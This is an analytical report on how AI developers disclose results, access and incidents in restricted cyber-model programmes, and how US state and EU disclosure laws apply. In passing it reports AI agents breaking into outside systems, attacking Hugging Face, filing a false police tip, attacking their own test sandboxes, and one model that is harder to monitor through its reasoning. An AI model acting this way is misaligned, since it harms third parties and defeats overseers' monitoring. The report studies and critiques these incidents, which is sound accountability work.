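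Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, and the police were free to identify themselves. But Anthropic presented the cases as examples, so, like the misuse cases, they don't show how often such incidents happen. In September it had promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it publishes those criteria, outsiders can check whether a given incident should have been reported.

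#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI disclosed this promptly, the next day, but the attack was already public, so the disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than one nobody was expecting. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, argued in September that the public learned of the incident only because the agents had reached the open internet. He wanted companies to report near misses as well as failures.

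OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August, together with separate reports by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Readers could immediately compare OpenAI's account with two others. For the Claude breaches, readers had only Anthropic's July explanation until Anthropic itself revised it.

### What an outside reviewer adds

A reviewer with access to confidential evidence can judge things that ordinary readers can't, including whether a developer has good reasons for its redactions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR assessed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR used the unredacted report, internal material, written answers and interviews with staff, and considered the redactions justified on balance.

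A reviewer may also accept a report's conclusion without fully accepting the argument for it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. thezvi later summarised another METR review as questioning a risk report's method but affirming that the risk was low. In such cases, readers should base their confidence in the conclusion mainly on METR's judgement, because METR did not find the published argument fully convincing.

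METR was more critical of the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied heavily on evidence it had not published. Anthropic may still be right that the risk is very low.

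The scope of that review matters as much as its conclusion. METR reviewed only the section on automated research. The contractor chats without biology filters belonged to a different part of the risk assessment, and that gap in filtering was still open when Anthropic published the report. Someone who heard that METR had reviewed the February report could easily have assumed that an outsider had checked all of it.

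Anthropic also influences how much a reviewer can publish. In November, after about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, METR released a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public August risk report with a private version and found that the public one understated the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that these redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

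Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that omitting them made METR's work harder to check. He also said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Because it could lose that access by offending them, its published criticisms are more believable than its praise.

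METR is also investigating the breaches. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November study is separate from this work. Under an initial eight-week agreement, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. Both sides must agree to any extension. Gathering transcripts for METR in August, before the agreement was announced, had already led Anthropic to the breaches its first search had missed, including the one in January.

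## What OpenAI and Google have reported on their own programmes

OpenAI and Google also reserve some of their security models for approved users. Unlike Anthropic with Glasswing, neither company seems to have promised a public report on the results. Both have published figures anyway, and some are more useful than Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot in which security workers who proved their identity would face fewer blocks, with invitation-only access to more permissive models. The company offered $10 million in credits and expected to change the programme as it learned from early participants, but it did not commit to publishing what it learned.

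A week after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. This was a plan, and OpenAI did not report how many applicants it had approved or refused. With refusal figures, readers could test whether "clear, objective criteria" decide access, as the post says they should. OpenAI almost certainly has these figures, because it checks applicants' identities.

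OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers whose data it doesn't retain, or who reach its models through another company's platform, because it sees less of what they do. It did not estimate how much use comes from these customers.

OpenAI's largest figures on fixes come from Codex Security, a code-scanning product. In April, OpenAI said the product had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity flaws. By 22 June, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI put the larger number in its graphic. It did not explain how the software decides, and a finding could disappear because somebody deleted the code. It also gave no total for findings, so readers can't work out a fix rate.

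### Daybreak and Patch the Planet

On 11 May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines its security models, Codex Security and outside partners (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*). In June it added Patch the Planet, in which it pays engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits and other researchers to help open-source projects. By November, OpenAI's *Daybreak* web page listed 65 projects, 1,885 issues "surfaced for validation", 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted.

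Maintainers had therefore accepted 69% of the patches. If each patch resolves one issue, 24% of the issues had led to an accepted fix, compared with 1.7% of Anthropic's open-source candidates. But the programmes work very differently. Trail of Bits gives each selected project a week of an engineer's time, and the projects choose to take part, while many of Anthropic's reports went to maintainers who had not asked for them. The comparison is further evidence that too few people are available to make repairs.

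Some of the 458 patches may not fix vulnerabilities. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits counted 37 merged patches from the first week and explained that its merges included new tests, scanning tools and features. OpenAI's page also gives no severities, dates or list of findings. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI said that "some project-specific details" would follow as disclosure progressed, but set no date.

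Outsiders can recover part of the list from public credits. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, maintains an index called *Vulnerability Credits*, which has 27 differently worded credits containing "OpenAI". The three most common appear in 26, 18 and 15 advisories. Adding up these figures would not give a reliable count of flaws, partly because one advisory can credit several people.

A few individual findings are more informative. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex had flagged patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities in dnsmasq, a small network program, so readers know it missed two. Two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. If they withdrew because of the patch, other researchers had already found the same flaw, and the fix removed a working attack.

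#### What each access tier adds

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI measured how often each combination of model and tier completed requests for advanced work, such as building a chain of exploits.

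| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Readers can't learn this from a list of permitted tasks like the one Anthropic publishes for its tiers. For the most dangerous requests, Blue is nearly the same as ordinary access, so a membership total that combined Blue and Red would greatly overstate how many people have a model that writes exploits. The 95% also indicates what a thief could do with a stolen Red account. OpenAI ran the test itself and has not published how often approved users misuse either tier. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists safeguards, such as logging and monitoring, that engagements "can include" when security companies use the models on behalf of customers, so it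 is unclear how many engagements have them.

In its August announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored worse than the general model on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI put the lower score down to shorter, less detailed reports.

OpenAI also wrote that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 vulnerabilities in "a popular operating system kernel", three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. It was right not to name products whose flaws were still unfixed. But it published no hash commitments, so when fixes appear, readers won't be able to tell which of them belong to the 400. OpenAI also did not say whether people had checked the kernel findings, though it wrote that its researchers had validated the model's findings in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript.

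### The limited release of Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber capabilities in its risk framework. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before. It said government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test the model.

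On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. It promised to publish details of its safety testing in a system card at launch. This is the closest OpenAI came to Glasswing's 90-day promise, since it names both a document and a time. But a system card published at launch cannot cover what the testers later find and fix. Fortune (2026) reported that a "handful" of partners would get the full features, and that OpenAI considers sales of defensive security a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to publish the testers' successes.

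Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the effect of separate classifiers. OpenAI expected the safeguards to obstruct more legitimate work than it wanted, but gave no false-alarm rate.

OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Without the number of tests, readers can't tell how strong this result is. If Astra made no such attacks in 20 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

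According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), Astra is also harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. This weakness matters because OpenAI's monitors check that reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour.

### Google's agents and restricted models

Google DeepMind and Project Zero built Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities. Google runs it internally, so there are no outside users to approve. In *A summer of security*, Google promised to report the agent's findings through its usual disclosure process and list every publicly disclosed one on an issue tracker. The promise applies to each finding and has no end date.

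Google announced Big Sleep's first 20 findings in August 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* quoted Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, calling this part of a "commitment to transparency". Most of the flaws were in open-source programs such as ImageMagick and FFmpeg, and iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported impact ratings from low to high. The count of 20 does not show how many false leads people had to discard.

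Google DeepMind's reporting on CodeMender, its patching agent, has the opposite gap. In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months, but not how many it had submitted. They planned to publish technical papers "in the coming months". In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free bug-finding service for open-source projects. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledged that AI-written patches often take maintainers more time than they save, and said that Google engineers would review each patch first. An acceptance rate would show whether this review works, but the post doesn't give the number of patches offered or accepted.

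#### Who gets the cyber models

Google announced its first restricted cyber model of 2026 on 21 July. Popa and Flynn (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that they ran it and two public models on V8 for a fixed number of attempts. The restricted model found 55 confirmed issues, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Only ten of the 55 were missed by both public models.

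This is close to the comparison Glasswing lacks, and it makes the restricted model's advantage look modest. At least one public model had found 45 of the 55 issues, or 82%. The other ten may have been the most dangerous, but Google did not report their severity. Opus 4.6 was also an older competing model by then. In a related test, Google explained that newer competing models refused the work.

Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria. In September Google launched the Fairwind Program for a successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, listed the groups that get priority, including governments, infrastructure operators and major technology platforms, and counted more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's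 *Fairwind Program* says that only "a set of" partners gets the cyber models, so 650 is not the number of organisations with access. Google checks applicants' backgrounds, forbids resale and requires partners to track their employees' use. Partners should have usage records that Google could collect and summarise, but Google has not promised to do so.

#### Repairs to Chrome

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reported 1,072 security bugs fixed in two releases of its own browser, Chrome, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. Google says it publicly documents every security bug that reaches the main version of the browser, so outsiders can check the total against release notes.

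Readers cannot tell how much of the increase to credit to AI, because Google did not separate the bugs its agents found from those that outside researchers reported. Outside reports had also risen, and by March Chrome had received more of them than in all of 2025. The agents also used a mixture of models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download. As with Anthropic's internal fixes, there is no figure for bugs still open.

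### What Project Zero's early notices let outsiders compute

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws before vendors had fixed them, which Willis (2025) called "Reporting Transparency". Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date of the 90-day deadline. It withholds all technical details. Big Sleep also joined the trial.

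Willis wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier producing a fix and the makers of phones and other products adopting it. With early notice, those makers know to expect a fix, and the public can measure how long it takes.

On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 107 reports from 2026. Vendors had closed 57, 44 were open and within the deadline, and six were overdue. The median time to fix the 57 was 42 days, which understates how long fixes take because it leaves out the open reports.

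A fairer calculation uses only the 46 reports that were at least 90 days old:

- Vendors fixed 37 within 90 days, or 80%.
- They fixed three more between 4 and 11 days late.
- Six were still open.
- The median time to fix, counting the open reports, was about 70 days.

The "fixed" list may include a few reports that vendors closed without a repair, because Project Zero also moves those there.

Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of them had been open for 231 days. Among the 46 older reports, Google had fixed five of the ten about its own products, while other vendors had fixed 35 of the 36 about theirs. Google publishes this embarrassing comparison every week, which makes the rest of the table more believable.

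The table also has a column for the first date on which a user's device was known to have the fix. Project Zero could fill it in for only 11 of the 57 closed reports, even though the team is well funded and tries to track installation.

Project Zero's table includes the product and the report date, which Anthropic's ledger leaves out until disclosure, but it lacks the ledger's severity ratings and proof of what each report contained. If a developer published all four, readers could calculate patch rates by the age of the report and later check that the findings had not changed.

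Early notices may be harder to justify for Anthropic's thousands of reports than for Project Zero's, most of which go to large companies. Willis argued that such notices are "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", but one naming a small library would tell attackers where to point their own AI models, and the danger grows as such searches get cheaper. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about early notices. Anthropic could name only large vendors in its notices and publish just the report dates for everyone else.

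### The programmes compared

In this table, "not published" means the developer's pages about the programme leave the information out. "Not found" means searches up to mid-November 2026 did not locate the information, though it may exist.

| Programme | Promise | Deadline | Counts with denominators | Per-finding records | Access data | Safeguard data | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
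| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Lessons, fixes and improvements | 6 July 2026 | 629 patches from 5,087 reports | Ledger with hashes | About 200 organisations, mostly unnamed; refusals not found | Selected misuse cases; rates not found | Maintainers, CVE records, VulnCheck |
| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Not found | None | Not published | Not published | "Thousands" of people planned; refusals not published | Not published | Not found |
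| Daybreak (OpenAI) | More project details; a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber | None | 458 of 661 patches accepted, from 1,885 issues | A few named flaws; full list not published | Some partners named; approvals not published | Completion rates by tier; misuse not published | CVE credits; Trail of Bits, a paid partner |
| Astra's cyber features (OpenAI) | Safety tests in a system card | At launch | Not published | Not published | A "small group"; number not published | 91.5% refusal rate in tests; false alarms not published | Promised tests by governments and safety groups |
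| Big Sleep (Google) | Early notices; list of disclosed flaws | About a week for notices; 90 days for details | 20 flaws in first batch; current total not found | Public tracker announced; entries not found | Internal tool | Not found | Maintainers' records |
| CodeMender (Google) | Technical papers | "Coming months" from October 2025 | 72 fixes accepted; number submitted not published | Full list not found | Projects can opt out | Human review; error rate not published | Projects' public code |
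| Fairwind and earlier pilot (Google) | Not found | None | 55 V8 issues in a test, against 47 and 36; partners' results not published | Not published | Over 650 partners; number with the model not published | Rules for partners; misuse not published | Not found |

### The penalty for openness

The table shows that Anthropic has published the most about individual findings, which gave its critics most of their material. VulnCheck could count duplicates, late disclosures and missing fixes only because Anthropic kept a public ledger. OpenAI has not published enough detail for anyone to do the same with the 400 kernel flaws it reported.

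Developers that don't publish figures do attract some criticism, though a missing figure is harder to turn into a headline than a bad one. The small blog Patch Day Alert faulted OpenAI in *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own*. But the same article cited the under-1% patch rate that Anthropic had disclosed for Mythos Preview's findings, and so used Anthropic's disclosure as evidence in a complaint about OpenAI.

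The table can't show how large the penalty is, because Glasswing was also the best-known programme and the only one with a dated promise to report on its results. It would probably have attracted more scrutiny anyway.

Selective publication makes the problem worse. OpenAI's 24% covers projects that chose to work with its engineers. If the 400 kernel flaws lie outside that total and remain unfixed, including them would lower the rate to 20%. It was not dishonest of OpenAI to report on Patch the Planet separately, but a reader who ranked the companies by their published rates would favour the one that had counted less of its work.

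Even if a developer never promised to publish a result, its silence is weak evidence that the result is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer that has made no promise publishes a good patch rate 50% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Silence then lowers a reader's belief that the rate is good from 50% to 38%. If a promise raises those chances of publication to 95% and 60%, silence lowers that belief to 11%. Silence after a promise is therefore much stronger evidence of poor results than silence without one. But if readers considered only this evidence, they would encourage developers to promise nothing. Readers should therefore count a refusal to commit against a developer's openness, even if it reveals little about its results.

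OpenAI knows how many people it has approved for Daybreak Red, and Google knows how many Fairwind partners can use its cyber model. Each could publish its total without helping an attacker. The companies may not know how many flaws their partners have fixed in private code, so their silence about those fixes is weaker evidence than their silence about the totals.

When a developer hasn't published a figure, readers comparing programmes should allow for a wide range of values, including ones worse than another developer's published figure. Anthropic's 12.4% patch rate is a reason to ask OpenAI for the same figure across all the flaws it has reported, and Google for its partners' results. Until they answer, Anthropic's figure doesn't suggest that either has done better.

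## How voluntary reports compare with AI disclosure laws

No AI disclosure law required Anthropic to publish its dashboard, and none requires OpenAI or Google to publish a similar one. But these laws do require all three companies to publish other information about the same models, regardless of their voluntary commitments.

Three American states have passed AI disclosure laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois came third with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Anthropic's Glasswing report was due the same day.

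The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a short set of rules for general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details and includes a chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

The state laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws focus on catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The EU sets a lower threshold and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

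The table below shows the duties of large developers. Its entries for the American laws follow the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's unofficial copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
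|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, starts in 2027 and 2028 | Yes |
| Trigger for a report on a model | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same | Placing a model on the EU market |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; intended uses, restrictions and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed |
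| When the report is due | By the day of deployment | Same | Same; audit report within 30 days of receipt | Generally by the day of market placement |
| What the regulator gets | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a statement of ownership | Same as New York | Notification, framework, model report and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
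| Who verifies | No required outside audit | No required outside audit | Independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal requirements | Same | Same | Sensitive details in the public summaries |
| Maximum penalty for silence or falsehood | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York in the bill before enactment | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

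The Illinois penalties come from an earlier text of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly.

### The duties in force in December 2026

Only the Californian and European duties bind developers in December 2026. The National Law Review lists the safety framework and transparency report required by California's SB 53 among the obligations already in effect. The EU's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. The European rules applied without that penalty when Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026.

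Illinois's law takes effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The framework and annual audit requirements follow a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit the most significant difference from California and New York, neither of which requires one. The first audit reports are unlikely to appear before 2028, too late to help readers judge Glasswing's first year.

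### Whether restricted access counts as deployment

Under all three state laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Their definitions set no minimum number of users and do not require public access. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, likewise describes California's report as due when a developer makes a model available "to a third party". It would therefore be difficult for a developer to argue that a model available only to selected partners has not been released.

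Under an exception in California and New York law, giving a third party access to a model is not deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview to find out what it could do, so its access probably falls within the exception. Cisco and JPMorganChase received the model to find flaws in software, which is using it rather than developing or evaluating it, even if Anthropic also learned from the results.

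Anthropic has some grounds for claiming the exception, since it called the model a preview, promised to report what it had learned, and offered credits that covered partners' early use. But the exception depends on the *primary* purpose, and Anthropic's launch announcement described defensive security work. Anthropic also set a price for use after the credits ran out. Glasswing was therefore very probably a deployment under California law, although no court ruling on the question has been found.

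Illinois also excludes access given mainly for "researching" the model. This helps a developer that gives a model to academics who study its behaviour. It helps Glasswing less, because most partners were using the model to research other software.

#### The date of the first use

If Glasswing was a deployment, California's SB 53 required Anthropic to publish a transparency report by the day it gave partners the model. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card on launch day, 7 April, and a system card counts as the report if it contains the required information. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. If any partner had started using one on its own code before 7 April, the report would have been due earlier, unless that use was mainly evaluation.

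#### Versions with fewer blocks

It is less clear whether a developer must publish a new report when it lifts safeguards for approved users. The state laws require one for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but they don't define the phrase. The developer has to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, and a developer could argue that removing a classifier changes the service around the model but not the model itself. OpenAI would find that harder to argue for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained specially for security work.

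This gap matters because a restricted version can complete nearly all the advanced attack requests that the general model with ordinary access almost never completes, as OpenAI's tests of its Daybreak tiers showed. A regulator concerned with risk would want a new assessment after a change that large, whatever the developer called it.

#### The European test

The EU AI Act applies once a developer places a model on the market, which means making it available in the Union for the first time. Supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity counts, even if the customer pays nothing, so free credits don't take Glasswing outside the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines list access through an API or a cloud service as examples. The Act exempts research and development before a model is placed on the market, but supplying a finished model for partners' own security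 work is hard to describe as research and development.

The main uncertainty is whether and when Anthropic placed the model on the EU market. Its named launch partners were all headquartered in the United States, and it isn't clear whether their European offices used the model in April. By June the programme covered more than 15 countries, and the Financial Times reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access. If the report is right, Anthropic had probably placed the model on the EU market by then.

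The code of practice supports treating restricted models as covered by the rules, because its examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users at first and widening it gradually. A developer can therefore describe a restricted programme as one of its safeguards when it reports to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.

#### Programmes that the laws may miss

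Google runs Big Sleep internally, and third parties receive its findings but not the model, so the state laws would not require a transparency report for that use alone. They do require private summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Google's restricted Gemini Flash models are smaller than its flagships and could fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. In that case the state laws would require no report on them, no matter how many partners had access. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a model falls below the threshold.

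Most Glasswing partners have no duties either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. Scanning its code with Claude does not make JPMorganChase a frontier developer. Google might be one because of its own models, but that would not oblige it to report what it found with Anthropic's models.

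### What voluntary reports include and the laws leave out

None of the four laws requires a developer to publish the number of vulnerabilities found or fixed, the names of its partners, or the number of applicants it refused. A company could therefore comply with all four and still leave readers unable to tell whether its security programme had fixed anything. Anthropic has published the vulnerability figures and some partner names, but apparently not the number of applicants it refused.

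Under the nearest state requirement, which concerns access, a transparency report must describe the model's intended uses and "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on them. For Glasswing, one sentence limiting the model to defensive security work by approved organisations might be enough. The requirement concerns how people may use the model and probably doesn't cover how the developer chooses those people. Anthropic's help page for the Cyber Verification Program, which lists acceptable credentials, is already much more detailed.

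The documents developers prepare under EU rules may contain more. The Act's technical documentation covers how a provider distributes its model, and signatories to the code are expected to monitor a model after release and keep their report to the AI Office up to date. An honest update on a restricted cyber model should mention serious problems with approved users. But these documents go to the regulator to help it supervise the company, and the public may see only a summary, which the code requires only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

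Much of the difference comes from timing, because the state laws require the main public report when a model comes out, before partners have had time to fix much. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish material changes within 30 days, but they don't have to report what a release achieved. A developer that promises to report after 90 days, as Anthropic did, commits to publishing information that the statutory report can't contain.

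The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out part of what worried Anthropic about Mythos. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal asked a model to write an exploit and then directed the attack himself, the attack might cause a billion dollars of damage without meeting that definition. A developer could therefore omit such misuse from its statutory risk summary, although it is one of the main reasons to restrict a cyber model. Many developers still discuss it in their system cards.

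New York could eventually require more disclosure, because the RAISE Act lets the new office that enforces it consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could, for example, try to require figures on access and misuse from developers that run restricted programmes. Requiring counts of fixed software flaws would be harder to justify, because the Act deals with the risks of models, not their benefits.

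### What the laws add

#### A duty to publish by a fixed date

Anthropic set its own deadline for the Glasswing report and never said whether it had met it. By contrast, a large developer can face a penalty under SB 53 if it deploys a frontier model without publishing a compliant report. Its rivals have the same duty, so publishing does not single a company out for criticism. OpenAI gains an advantage from saying less about its patch rate, but not from saying less about its risk assessments.

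For the same reason, the existence of a compulsory document is little evidence of candour, so readers have to compare the contents. Illinois should make this easier by requiring the summaries in machine-readable form. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says this is meant to help people verify claims about models. But a standard file format doesn't guarantee comparable measures, since one developer could give a failure rate and another could write that testing was satisfactory.

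#### Incident reports, mostly out of public view

The state laws require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to, changes to or theft of model weights without permission, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

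Most of the known incidents at these companies would probably not qualify. Unapproved users gained access to Mythos Preview in April and used it, but nobody has reported that they took its weights or injured anyone. Claude's break-ins at outside organisations and its false tip to the Philadelphia police also caused no known deaths or injuries. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a closer case. It could meet the fourth definition, depending on whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself and how one describes the purpose of their test.

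The European code is broader and includes serious cybersecurity breaches in which a model was involved, with a first report due within five days. Anthropic identified three break-ins by 24 July and told the public six days later. If the break-ins were serious enough and involved models on the EU market, Anthropic should have told the AI Office at least a day before it told the public.

A short deadline also doesn't help until somebody notices the incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers it, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Neither rule would have shortened the roughly three months in which the first Claude breaches went unnoticed, but New York's wording makes it harder for a company to postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate.

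Outsiders won't normally see the reports. All three states exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised annual totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Anthropic's voluntary accounts of its breaches gave dates, the models involved and an explanation of the cause that changed over time. They are far more informative to an ordinary reader than a state report of, say, two incidents at unnamed companies. The confidential reports are still useful to a regulator, who can compare them with what the company later tells the public.

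#### Reasons for redactions, and a copy kept

The state laws let developers remove information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and must keep the original for five years.

This is a clear improvement on Anthropic's promise to report fixes "that can be disclosed", which did not say on what grounds something could be left out. If the state rules had applied to programme reports, Anthropic would have had to say in May whether it was withholding the total number of partners' fixes for security, commercial or other permitted reasons. A figure it had not collected would not count as a redaction, so readers could have told whether Anthropic was withholding the total or did not have it.

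The permitted reasons for redaction are broad and include trade secrets, which Anthropic could probably have cited for the passages it removed from its August risk report, omissions that METR later criticised. A stored original protects readers only if someone eventually reads it, and California gives no outside reviewer a routine right to do so. Illinois will give its auditors access to unredacted versions, though the developer may require them to read these on its premises and forbid them to make copies.

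California's law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The press has reported that the Pentagon is a member of Glasswing, so a contract of this kind might in principle override a state disclosure duty for that programme.

#### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban could cover a voluntary programme report, a blog post or an interview, because it isn't limited to documents the law requires. A separate rule bars large developers from misstating how well they follow their own safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have the same rules.

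Many statements in a programme report would still fall outside these laws. If Anthropic exaggerated the number of patched flaws, that false claim might not be about catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A false claim that safeguards had blocked every attempt to obtain help with a biological weapon would be much more likely to be covered.

Honest mistakes are also protected if the statement was reasonable. Anthropic would probably rely on this exception for its "very low" risk rating of February 2026 because, according to the public account, it did not yet know about the contractor chats without biology filters. A court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable for Anthropic not to know.

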